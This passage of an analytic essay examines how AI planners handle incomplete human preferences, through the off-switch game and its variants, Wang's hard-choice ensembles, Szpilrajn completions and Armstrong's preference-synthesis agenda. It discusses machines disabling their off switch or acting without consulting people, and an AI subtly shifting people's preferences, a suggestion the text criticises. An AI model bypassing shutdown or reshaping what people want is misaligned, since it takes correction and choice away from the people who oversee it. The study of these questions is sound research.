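The same example shows the bias towards the status quo. People can rate familiar outcomes fairly precisely, so a familiar outcome has a narrow range of ratings and passes a moderate floor. A new outcome has a wide range and fails because the low end is below the floor, even if most of the range is high. The planner therefore keeps to familiar outcomes, which stops people from gathering the evidence that would narrow the range for new ones. This matters little if the familiar options are good, but if they are all bad, the planner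 still picks one of them.

### When the set leaves out what people value

A plan that passes on every admissible function can still be unsafe if the set is incomplete. Suppose a designer stored the friendship and privacy functions but had never heard of the group that cares about tradition. The designer would choose R at a floor of 4.5, and the planner would report that R had passed every test, even though R scores 4 on that group's function.

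More data may not correct this. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies programs that learn a reward function from data and then act on it. It considers the case in which the true function is some fixed error ε away from every candidate that the program can consider. For any learning method, it proves, some true reward function leads to a regret of the order of

√(Cε) + Rmax √(C log|F| / N),

where N is the number of observations, |F| is the number of candidate functions, Rmax is the largest possible reward, and C reflects how poorly the data cover the plans that matter. Four times as many observations halve the second term. The first term doesn't contain N, so no amount of data removes it.

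A wider set of utility functions is less likely to omit something people value, but it may leave no option that is acceptable under all of them. Designers can get some protection by making the set wider for irreversible outcomes, where a missing value would do the most damage, than for reversible ones.

Formal checking doesn't remove this trade-off. The Open Agency Architecture, which David Dalrymple proposed in 2022, and the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, aim to have software check an AI system's plans against a model of the world and a written specification before anyone relies on them. The threshold rule could be part of such a specification, because a program can try to prove that every function in the set rates the plan at or above the floor. But the proof covers only what the specification contains, so if its writers gave W a single number, the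 plan could pass the check without anyone noticing that people had never been able to rate W.

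## Models of deferring to a human who has no answer

A planner that finds no plan acceptable under every admissible utility function can stop and let people decide. Whether it would do this without being forced to depends on what it expects to gain by asking. The best-known model of that decision is the off-switch game, which assumes that people have an answer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a machine and a person. The machine is considering an action and has three possible moves. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which gives a utility of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims only to maximise her utility, but it doesn't know how much the action would bring her.

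Suppose the action would move people from S to W+, which is worth 6.5 on the friendship function and −2.5 on the privacy function. Suppose also that people really have a single utility function, that the two functions share a scale, and that the machine assigns each an equal probability of being the right one. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 3.25, because people allow the move if the friendship function is right and stop it, for a value of 0, if the privacy function is right. The gain of 1.25 from waiting is the loss of 2.5 that people would prevent, multiplied by the one-half probability that the privacy function is right.

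The general result covers a rational person, meaning one who allows the action exactly when it benefits her. If U is the action's utility to her, the machine's gain from waiting is

min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }.

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a machine that is 90 per cent sure of the friendship column gains 0.25 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

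An ordinary planner with two candidate reward functions can replace them with their average without changing its plan. That shortcut fails here because the person's answer is evidence about which function is right, which requires her answer to depend on what she values. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth a fraction of the value of acting, and the machine would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

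People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A machine that is certain of a person's utility function will wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. If it knows that an action is worth 2 to her and that she wrongly stops such actions one time in ten, waiting is worth 1.8, so it acts.

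A machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences can still do better by deferring to her, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. In this model, the person allows an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β at 2, she allows the move to W+ 96 per cent of the time if the friendship column is right and 22 per cent of the time if the privacy column is right. Waiting is then worth about 2.85, which is still more than acting. With β at 10, she allows it 66 and 44 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth only about 1.59, less than acting, so the machine acts without consulting her.

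*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine can also be too uncertain about what people want. Such a machine waits so often that it is of little use, though one that is too sure has little reason to let people it considers irrational switch it off.

### Learning from a person's choices

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how the machine forms its beliefs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, models this process as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message that the other player acts on. Here the person sends a list of her choices between pairs of options. The machine estimates her utility function from the list, compares a new proposal with the status quo, and then implements the proposal, does nothing, or defers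 to her.

The human chooses with some random error. If the proposal is better than the status quo by d, she picks it with probability Φ(d/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of her errors. When d and σ both equal 1, she picks the better option 76 per cent of the time. Proposition 1 covers four cases.

| | She makes no errors | She makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is certain of her utilities | Deferring ties with the best other move | Deferring is never optimal |
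| The machine is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | It depends on the sizes of the errors and the uncertainty |

When the machine is certain of the human's utilities and she makes errors, deferring gives a weighted average of two known utilities, which is always below the larger one. When the machine is uncertain of her utilities and she makes no errors, deferring gives her the better of the two options whatever her utilities are, so on average it is at least as good as choosing either option in advance.

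Benavoli and colleagues checked the proposition with 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy choices from it, and had a simulated machine learn from those choices in four ways. One method kept only the most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to training a standard neural network. The other three also estimated how uncertain the result was, with different degrees of accuracy. The machine never deferred with the first method. It sometimes deferred with the other three, which led to similar decisions.

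The zero follows from the proposition, so the simulations add little evidence for it. It is more informative that the other three methods gave similar results, since a designer can apparently use a rough estimate of uncertainty and still get a machine that defers. The result counts against only those neural networks that give a single estimate without any measure of confidence.

The machine also has to choose what to propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare a rule that proposes the option with the largest expected improvement with one that proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. They call the second rule "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges, from which companies that charge by use profit. If the machine starts from S and assigns the two columns equal probability, the first rule proposes W+, with an expected improvement of 3.25. The second proposes R or P, which people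 would accept on either column. A machine that follows the second rule tends to ask questions that people can answer, but it might never raise the possibility of shared memory.

### What forced answers do to the learner

Now suppose the person has two utility functions instead of one, and the machine's designers make her choose between W+ and R although she can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she chooses by giving the friendship function weight w and the privacy function weight 1 − w, and that w varies from one occasion to the next.

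She therefore says W+ whenever w is above 7/18 (about 0.389), the weight at which W+ overtakes R. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she says W+ 61 per cent of the time. If she is asked twice and w is drawn independently each time, her answers differ almost half the time.

The paper's formula covers the more realistic case in which w clusters around an average t. If x is better than y by d₁ on one function and by d₂ on the other, then

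Pr(she says x) ≈ Φ( (t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) ), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s,

where a larger s means that w varies less. With t at one half and s at 20, she says W+ over R about 84 per cent of the time. She always says R over S, because R is better by 1 on both functions and no weighting changes that. So she is consistent on pairs that she can rank and inconsistent on pairs that she can't, and the inconsistency is greatest where the functions conflict most evenly.

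A machine that assumes she has a single utility function attributes her varying answers to error. In the example with evenly spread weights, it assigns her the average of the two columns, 6 for W+ and 5 for R, and counts the 39 per cent of her answers that are for R as mistakes. Waiting for her answer would then be worth about 5.6, and imposing W+ would be worth 6. By Proposition 1, a machine with no uncertainty about her utilities therefore never defers, even though she has done nothing irrational and has never said that W+ is better.

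A machine that tracks its uncertainty may defer for a while. But each forced answer makes it more certain of the average, while the apparent errors don't go away, so in this model it would eventually stop asking.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of training language models on human choices is flawed because annotators must always pick one answer. The harm in practice depends on how often annotators face pairs they can't rank, which Benavoli and colleagues don't measure. They also assume that the weight is random, but people might instead fall back on a habit, such as always choosing the more familiar option. Their answers would then be consistent, and the machine would learn a firm preference that they don't have.

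Danan pointed out that a recorded choice can reflect a preference, indifference or a gap in preferences. Wang adds the case of a traveller who finds it hard to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona and then forms a preference by thinking it over. A machine that learns only from recorded choices can't tell that this happened.

### Allowing people not to answer

As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person decline to rank two options and having the machine learn several utility functions at once. In their demonstration, the person could keep more than one option in each choice. From 100 such choices among 60 options, a program recovered two functions that reproduced her pattern of choices. They distinguish this case from one in which a person declines because the difference is too small to notice, as with two nearly identical cups of coffee. That person still has one utility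 function, and Proposition 1 applies to her with small changes.

Proposition 5 then repeats the four cases with a pair of utilities for each option. One move now dominates another only if it is better on both utility functions. If the person is rational, nothing dominates deferring, whether or not the machine is uncertain. If she makes errors and the machine is certain, some other move dominates deferring. If she makes errors and the machine is uncertain, the result varies. Benavoli and colleagues think this restores the case for deferring.

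The proposition assumes Bewley's inertia, meaning that the human keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better. Deferring over an unranked pair therefore has the same result as doing nothing. For example, if people live with R and the machine proposes W+, they keep R if the machine defers. Without the inertia assumption, the model would not specify what deferring leads to.

The result is also weaker than Proposition 1. It shows that deferring is permissible, since it isn't dominated, but not that it is best. Imposing W+ without asking gives 10.5 on friendship and 1.5 on privacy, which R's 5 and 5 don't dominate either. Benavoli and colleagues say that in such cases the machine remains undecided and takes no action, but that is a further assumption about the machine, which a designer would have to build in.

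The claim about an uncertain machine and a rational person also seems too strong as stated. Suppose the machine thinks it equally likely that a proposal gains 6 on friendship and loses 2 on privacy, or loses 2 on friendship and gains 6 on privacy. Either way, the person can't rank it against the status quo and keeps what they have, so deferring gains nothing. Acting at once gains an average of 2 on both functions, so it dominates deferring. The proof treats each function separately, as though the person could accept a proposal's gains on one function and refuse its losses on the other. The same failure can occur with the normally distributed beliefs that the proof uses. If the gain on each function has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two gains are independent, acting gains an average of 1 on each function and deferring about 0.91.

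This is the dispute over Hare's two closed boxes in another form. Acting has the higher expected utility on both functions, although people don't prefer any of its possible results to the status quo. A machine that follows Hare's prospectism would therefore act without asking people. A machine that follows Competitiveness, the principle that Bales and colleagues defend, could still defer, because keeping the status quo is not worse than the proposal in either case. So allowing people not to answer isn't enough to make a machine ask them, because that also depends on its rule for choosing under uncertainty.

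### What asking achieves

In the off-switch game, waiting is valuable because the person's answer shows whether the action is good for her. If she has no ranking but must answer, her answer shows only which weighting of her values came to mind. The machine gains nothing from waiting for such an answer, much as it gains nothing when she presses the switch at random.

Repeated questions make this worse. If people say W+ 61 per cent of the time and the machine takes one such answer as permission, it has an 85 per cent chance of permission by the second request and 94 per cent by the third, even if every request is honest and every answer is voluntary. The off-switch game has only one round, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Benavoli and colleagues, leaves repeated interaction for later research. A designer could count a question as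 settled once people have declined to rank the options, and reopen it only if those people ask or learn something relevant.

Asking also takes people's time. Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message and find that a machine with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a person who makes no errors, because it would learn nothing from her answer. An uncertain machine defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. In the example of moving from S to W+, it would ask if the penalty were less than 1.25. They advise a person who values her supervisory role not to penalise the machine for sending messages.

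Under this advice, a machine that correctly predicts that people have no ranking of the options expects to end up with the status quo whether it asks or not. If asking takes any time or effort, the machine does better to keep the status quo without asking, and people would never learn that the other option existed. The model leaves out the benefit of asking in such cases. People may form a preference once they think about the question, or they may care about being the ones who decide.

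Some decisions must be made too quickly to ask a human. Wang points out that a self-driving car would defeat its own purpose and could cause accidents if it handed every hard choice to its passenger, and he expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and war. He thinks the failure to recognise hard choices matters most where a machine makes decisions rarely and slowly. Choosing whether to introduce shared memory is that kind of decision, so delay is a weak reason not to ask.

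### An instruction people can give

People who can't rank W+ against R may still be certain that they want the machine to stop. Benavoli and colleagues therefore treat the shutdown instruction separately from the task in their model mentioned earlier, which needs no gap in the machine's own preferences.

In the simplest version of these models, an action's utility is its task utility plus a bonus if the machine's state, on or off, matches the instruction. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, because if being switched off had a fixed value, the machine would always seek it or always avoid it. The bonus must also be larger than the total the machine could gain from its tasks. A bonus of 10 outweighs one task worth 6.5 but not two of them, and since the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always enough.

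They therefore use a lexicographic utility that ranks compliance above the tasks. They recommend building this priority in, because a machine could easily learn it wrongly from examples. If the data recorded people's choices about shutdown but not the instruction in force at the time, the machine would learn to prefer whichever state people had chosen more often.

Strict priorities are hard to apply when results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a machine with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk. They think a shutdown instruction is easier, since its meaning is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects. Even so, a machine that could make its compliance slightly more likely would put that ahead of any task, as in Herzberg's model of infinite value. The priority also gives no guidance about W+ and R when people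 let the machine continue.

### When the machine knows more

The off-switch game also assumes that the person has all the information the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that a machine can do better by not deferring, even if the person is perfectly rational and she and the machine have the same utility function.

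In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one version, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the payoff from running the code. The payoff from not running it is zero.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
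|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The machine can do better than always waiting for permission. If it always waits, the human knows only which version her own computer runs. The code loses 1 on average if her computer runs 1.0, so she stops it, and gains 2 on average if it runs 2.0, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four combinations of code and computer version is 1. The machine can instead run the code for 1.0 without asking, which gains 3 or loses 1 depending on her version, and wait only when it has the code for 2.0. She then allows the code only if her computer runs 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

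Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person has all of its relevant information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all of hers. Between these extremes, the effect of information is hard to predict. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can reduce how often the machine defers under the best policy, and so can some limited forms of communication.

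A planner that has simulated shared memory in detail will know far more than people do about how such a world would work. If it could pass on everything it knew, people could make the decision themselves with the same knowledge. In practice they could absorb only a summary, and the planner would choose what went into it. If people have no answer because their tastes are incomplete, even full information would not give them one. Knowing more about the consequences therefore gives a machine no special authority over the choice between friendship and privacy. A model with a single shared payoff loses this distinction between knowledge and authority.

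Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences in belief undermine their guarantees. They suggest treating the person and the machine as agents with different utilities and leave the details to future work.

### Objections to the rationality assumptions

In 2025 Neth disputed the assumptions about rationality behind the off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues summarise and answer several of his objections. One is that computing exact Bayesian beliefs is intractable, and they reply that their simulated machines also deferred when using approximate beliefs. Another is that people may deceive the machine, and they prove that in their game a person does best by reporting her choices honestly, because the machine has the same objective as she does. The proof covers only one person, and they expect that deception may arise among several. For example, a group that cares about privacy would have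 a reason to exaggerate if the machine averaged the group's answers with everyone else's.

Neth also argues that a machine should use a set of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for precise ones. Benavoli and colleagues answer that a machine with precise beliefs can learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. Theirs did, but this doesn't show that the machine's own beliefs should be precise. The argument for waiting depends on the value of information, and when a machine uses a set of probabilities, new information can widen their range, as in Karni and Vierø's urn. A machine with such beliefs might be unable to rank asking against acting.

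Another objection, still open, is that a machine may not update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or may decide not to update them at all when people state their preferences. The guarantee depends on the machine treating answers as evidence, so it doesn't apply to a machine that ignores what people say.

### Recognising when to ask

A machine can defer at the right times only if it can recognise when people have no ranking of the options. Wang thinks that agents built as optimisers can't, since neither a weighted total nor a list of Pareto-optimal options identifies the hard choices. Training a model to balance several goals, as developers do with language models, doesn't help either, because the training fixes the trade-offs in advance.

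Some engineers might look instead at how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Wang objects that an even spread could mean the options are equally good, the model lacks information, or the choice is hard. He accepts that a model could in principle learn from labelled examples to predict which choices people find hard. But he doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably tell a gap in their preferences from indifference or ignorance, and he thinks leaving the labels to a few experts would lack democratic legitimacy. Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that his doubt about respondents is too pessimistic for simple gambles, since their subjects rarely answered "I don't know" about identical options. His doubt is more reasonable for unfamiliar worlds.

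Wang thinks the failure matters even if everyone agrees about values. Suppose all the experts on ethics agree that fairness and efficiency both count and that no exact exchange rate between them is correct. The machine then has no disagreement to settle and no missing fact to discover, but it would still misrepresent the experts' view if it used a fixed exchange rate. Wang adds that people may reasonably distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard. His example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, and whom we would worry about if he found the choice easy.

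Wang's proposed remedy is an ensemble of reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. If all the models favour one option, the machine prefers it. If they all give a tie, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice. He bases this on work by Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible rankings of the options to members of a jury. Unlike robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that does well across a range of uncertain weights, the ensemble approach doesn't require assuming that one set of weights is correct.

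The ensemble is a finite admissible set with the unanimity rule, so it can represent a gap. Suppose three models give friendship weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They rate W+ at 4.2, 5.1 and 6, and all three rate R at 5. Their rankings of W+ and R differ, so the machine asks the human. Their rankings of W and R also differ, so the small improvement from W to W+ doesn't remove the gap.

Whether the machine detects a gap depends on which weights the designer includes. With weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, all three models favour W+, so the machine would go ahead without asking anyone. Weights this close together detect options that are nearly tied under the typical weighting, but miss choices like this one, where people might reasonably give friendship much less weight. The designer therefore needs to know the full range of permissible weights, and can only get it from the people who can't rank the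 options.

Wang proposes the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model, so designers would have to decide where it is worth using. It also helps a machine recognise a hard choice but doesn't resolve it. If people are available, the machine can report how the models disagree and the values each one represents, which is more useful than asking for a bare yes or no. If they aren't, Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine for a choice like Lisbon or Barcelona but often inappropriate for one like the student's.

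## Proposals for building a complete ordering from partial ones

Designers who don't want a planner to stop or ask whenever it finds two options unranked can fill in the missing rankings beforehand by choosing a completion. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial ordering has one. His proof puts one of two unranked options above the other and adds whatever rankings transitivity then requires. This can't cause a contradiction unless the two were already ranked in the opposite direction, and they weren't ranked at all. Repeating the step until no pair is unranked gives a completion. With infinitely many options the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that a completion exists without giving a way to construct it.

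### Twenty completions of five options

The proof works whichever of the two options is ranked higher, so most partial orderings have many completions. In the table of five options, people rank R above S, P above S, and W+ above W. Leaving out ties, 20 complete orderings keep all three rankings. W+ comes first in eight of them, R in six and P in six. The 20 orderings share only the three rankings that people already hold, so keeping only what they all share brings back every gap.

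Most of the 20 completions fail once lotteries are included. A completion that satisfies independence and continuity and keeps people's preferences between lotteries must be a weighted average of the two utility functions, and such averages produce only six strict orderings.

| Weight on friendship | Ordering, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.278 | R, P, S, W+, W |
| 0.278 to 0.333 | R, P, W+, S, W |
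| 0.333 to 0.375 | R, P, W+, W, S |
| 0.375 to 0.389 | R, W+, P, W, S |
| 0.389 to 0.444 | W+, R, P, W, S |
| above 0.444 | W+, W, P, R, S |

To pick one option, a planner only has to determine whether the weight on friendship is above 0.389, not which row is right. Moving from R to W+ gains 5.5 points of friendship and loses 3.5 points of privacy, so W+ is better if a point of privacy is worth less than about 1.57 points of friendship. People who can't name an exact exchange rate may still be sure that a point of privacy is worth more than 3 points of friendship, or less than 1, and either would settle the choice.

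A judgment about another pair can also settle the choice. If people decided that S was better than W+, the weight would have to be below 0.278 and R would come first. If they decided that W was better than P, it would have to be above 0.444 and W+ would come first. But a preference for W over S would leave the choice open, since either R or W+ can come first when the weight is above a third. A designer can therefore work out which questions would settle a decision before asking any of them, though Szpilrajn's theorem doesn't determine the answers.

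### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function, based on what goes on in that person's mind. He estimated that the agenda had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI. He chose a utility function because it is less likely than other kinds of goal to change when an AI modifies itself, and easier to carry over to new situations. He described the function as something to construct, not discover, and he wanted it to be adequate rather than elegant.

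*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want, so Armstrong looks for preferences inside people's mental models. A partial preference compares situations that differ in only one respect, as in "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Each one has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong accepts that the designer is making an assumption by treating these as the person's preferences.

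People aren't thinking about most of their partial preferences at any given moment, so the procedure has to ask about them. Because questions can create preferences, Armstrong allows only short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. A long description of shared memory, for example, might persuade someone as well as inform them. A questioner trying to maximise the resulting utility function would have a reason to steer the answers, so Armstrong also wants to remove that incentive.

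He gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, because features that go together in ordinary life may not occur together there. For example, a preference for "natural" products makes little sense in a very different world. People who use the word usually also mean healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply elsewhere. Where an extreme situation stays ambiguous, he suggests giving it a slight negative value. A world of shared memory would probably be ambiguous in this way, so the procedure would penalize W and W+ even if the people surveyed had no such bias.

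#### From partial preferences to numbers

Armstrong changed his formal definition of a partial preference twice. The original compared two otherwise identical worlds, such as one where a person gets a chocolate ice cream and one where she gets a kick in the groin. It couldn't express the view that more people are better than fewer, which ranks a whole series of worlds. He then used preorders, the kind of ordering the representation theorems start from. Preorders are transitive, rank every world as at least as good as itself, and may leave pairs unranked. In *Toy model piece #4* (2019), he gave them up because they allow so many structures that turning one into a utility function takes a complicated procedure.

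Armstrong's replacement is a rule that matches each world in some set with a worse one, and never matches two worlds with the same worse world. For "more people are better", the rule matches each world with the same world minus one person. Applying the rule repeatedly sorts the worlds into chains, and utility falls by equal steps along each chain. A reader asked how this could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since the rule would have to match one world with two others. Armstrong answered by splitting the preference into two.

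Chains can have very different lengths. In one of Armstrong's examples, the chain for a village stops at perhaps a few thousand people, while the chain for an interstellar civilisation with many uploaded minds runs far beyond the trillions. He scales each chain separately, so each step is much larger in the village. The choice of scale therefore implies a judgment about the value of an extra person.

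The next step is to combine the partial preferences. Armstrong first gave each one its own utility function and added up the weighted functions. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* (2019), he shows why this fails. Suppose a person prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all with a weight of 1. Each preference adds half a point to the better option and subtracts half a point from the worse one, so A and B both score 1 even though the person prefers A to B.

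| Option | Simple addition | Armstrong's revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

Addition makes A and B equally good, although the person prefers A. B ties with A because she compared B with more options that are worse. If she also preferred B to some option F, B would rank above A.

The revised rule treats each weight as the distance that should separate two options. It chooses the utility function U that minimises

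Σ wᵢ (wᵢ − (U(better) − U(worse)))²,

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th preference and the sum runs over all of them. The weight appears twice because Armstrong assumes that when people hold a preference weakly, they both see little difference between the options and care little about getting the order right. In the example, the steps from A to B and from B to C should each be 1, and so should the step from A to C. These can't all hold, so the rule settles on 0.67 for each of the short steps and 1.33 for the long one.

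The two methods also disagree about C and D, which the person never compared. Addition ranks D higher and the revised rule ranks C higher, although both follow roughly the same evidence.

When no preference connects two groups of options, Armstrong's rule shifts the groups until their average scores are equal. People's three rankings in the table of five options create two such groups, one with S, R and P and the other with W and W+. If each ranking has a weight of 1, R and P score 0.33, S scores −0.67, W+ scores 0.5 and W scores −0.5. W+ comes first, although nobody has compared a world with shared memory to one without it. If we add an option that is worse than S, again with a weight of 1, R rises to 0.75 and replaces W+ in first place, even though nobody would choose the added option.

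A reader of an earlier version made the same objection with two preferences, one about social connection in a world where everyone's needs are met and one about safety nets in a world of extreme poverty. No preference links the two kinds of world, so the good worlds would have the same average value as the bad ones.

#### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. For red cubes, it prefers the right bin to the wrong one with a weight of 20. It prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, with a weight of 12 each. The two steps through the floor add up to 24, not 20, so the procedure sets each step at 10.46 as a compromise. For blue eggs, each weight is 3 lower, and each step is worth 8.60.

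The robot also has preferences about a conveyor belt, but none between a blue egg on the belt and one anywhere else. The rule therefore gives the two groups the same average value, and some positions on the belt get a positive value, although by common sense they should all be neutral or bad. Armstrong calls these values very odd.

They disappear in the next step. The robot has a preference, with a weight of 2, that only the bins should matter. Such preferences about preferences raise or lower the weights of lower-level preferences. The two belt preferences have weights of 2 and 1, so this one reduces both to zero. Another, with a weight of 1, is for treating cubes and eggs alike, and it moves each weight by 1 towards equality. The values become about 9.8 for cubes and 9.2 for eggs. The procedure removed the mistake only because Armstrong happened to have given the robot a preference that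 excluded the belt and had enough weight to do so.

People's preferences about preferences could matter as much. Armstrong adds most preferences together, but for preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggests something close to taking the lowest score, because they seem more fragile. People couldn't rank W+ and R, but the procedure would, and its ranking would depend on how it classified privacy and friendship. W+ would come first if it counted both as ordinary concerns of equal weight, and R would if it counted both as part of people's identity and took the lower score.

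The procedure needs preferences about preferences to form levels, each referring only to the levels below it. Armstrong has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves. He worried most that people tend to reject values because someone imposes them. If an AI told people "this is what you really prefer", they would almost inevitably say no. He suggested letting them help build the function and, if we were confident it was safe, perhaps having the AI subtly shift their preferences towards it. A reader asked why people shouldn't change the function when they disagreed with it, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they found out about the shifting. The objection seems right, because an AI that is allowed to change what people want can make any completion of their preferences correct afterwards.

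#### Objections and extrapolation

Another reader wanted positive conscious experiences to exist but had no idea how to extend this preference to every possible universe, since nobody can tell whether an arbitrary physical system is conscious. The reader didn't see how standard machine learning could help. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but thought the difficulty belonged to an earlier step, where the procedure works out what people's concepts refer to. The difficulty is no easier to resolve at that step, and it is most of the problem for shared memory, because people who can't say whether recalling someone else's childhood is a form of friendship have a concept of friendship that doesn't cover the case.

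*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* is the longest criticism. Its writer was sympathetic but thought the procedure had too many hand-designed parts. The writer was particularly doubtful about preferences about preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out. The writer also gave an example of how people who agree on everyday cases can disagree sharply when technology creates new ones. Today, keeping someone healthy and keeping their organs in their present state lead to much the same actions. With better technology, a person who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while a person who wants to keep their body as it is would refuse.

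A commenter proposed finding every reasonable way to extend people's past judgments, constructing cases where the extensions disagree, and asking people about those cases until few extensions remain. This builds an admissible set and then questions people about its gaps, as Regan and Boutilier's planner does with rewards. The critic replied that people's answers about the distant future would be unprincipled, contradictory, and given without enough thought. The proposal works where people have a preference to report, but elsewhere it collects forced answers, with the effects that Benavoli and colleagues describe.

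Armstrong's later work concentrated on extending an AI's concepts sensibly to different situations, as described in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Physicists had to extend the concept of mass when they learned about special relativity, and an image classifier has to extend its concepts when it is given a new combination of sausage and bread. One open question is whether a concept has only one sensible extension.

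A partial ordering may have several completions, as the sorting robot shows. When purple cubes and eggs arrive, the robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a red one and scale the reward, or sort the new objects into two extra bins. All three options give the same result for every red cube and blue egg. Armstrong says that the better choice depends on how the machine learning generalises, on the designers' defaults, or on the robot's preferences about preferences.

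Stranger objects then arrive, some alive and some floating in the air, and the robot has a button that stops them from coming. A robot that values only correct sorting has no reason to press it, because it can ignore the objects. But if it also loses value whenever a cube or an egg leaves the room unsorted, and isn't sure whether the strange objects count as either, a cautious version would press the button. A small penalty unrelated to novelty might therefore lead it to prevent people from ever encountering something new.

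### Maximin as a cautious completion

The economists' proposals need much less information about people, because they assume that gaps in preferences come from beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues give axioms for two orderings, one of the preferences that a decision maker can defend and one of the choices she makes because "eventually, a decision will be made". Both are transitive and continuous, and both rank one option above another if its result is better in every state. The defensible ordering also satisfies independence and ranks all sure outcomes, but it may leave uncertain options unranked. Its axioms together give Bewley's unanimity rule.

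The ordering for choice is complete, but it satisfies independence (mixing two options with the same third option preserves their ranking) only when the third option is a sure outcome. Gilboa and colleagues explain why with a decision maker who knows nothing about some event. One bet pays 1 if the event happens, the other pays 1 if it doesn't, and she treats them as equally good. If each is mixed half and half with the first bet, the first bet is unchanged, but the second becomes an even chance of winning whether or not the event happens. Independence would require her to treat the two mixtures as equally good. She can answer that she called the original bets equal only by default, so that ranking doesn't justify further conclusions.

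They keep transitivity even for default choices. Someone who picks one option over a second, and the second over a third, but then refuses the first because the third is available, is choosing inconsistently even if her earlier picks were arbitrary. Their last axiom for this ordering is that if two options are equally good, an even mixture of them is at least as good as either. These conditions give maximin over a set of distributions, but this set may differ from the one the defensible ordering uses, and the two might not even overlap.

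Two axioms connect the defensible preferences to the complete ordering. Consistency keeps every defensible preference, and caution favours a sure outcome unless the uncertain option is defensibly at least as good. Suppose a bet pays 10 or loses 6, and the probability of winning lies between 0.3 and 0.6. At worst the bet loses 1.2 on average, so under every probability in that range it is at least as good as a sure loss of 1.2. By consistency, the complete ordering also ranks it at least as high. A sure loss of 1.1 is better than the bet when the probability of winning is 0.3, so the bet is not defensibly as good, and caution favours the sure loss. The same is true of every sure loss smaller than 1.2, so the bet's value in the complete ordering must be exactly −1.2.

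This result depends mostly on her caution. If she instead favoured the uncertain option unless she could defend the sure outcome as at least as good, the same reasoning would make the bet worth 3.6, its highest expected value. Both completions keep every preference she can defend. Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that caution is the only reasonable attitude, and also consider a version in which she chooses using a single probability distribution from the set.

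The argument also depends on sure outcomes that she can rank, because it measures every uncertain option against them. If the two columns are two views of what shared memory would do, the familiar outcomes S and R can serve as the measure, and W+ is worth 1.5. If the columns are two views of what matters, W+ is a sure outcome that people can't rank. The defensible ordering then violates the axiom that all sure outcomes are ranked, so the theorem doesn't apply. A designer could still use maximin, but would have to defend the common scale separately.

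### Confidence or hunches

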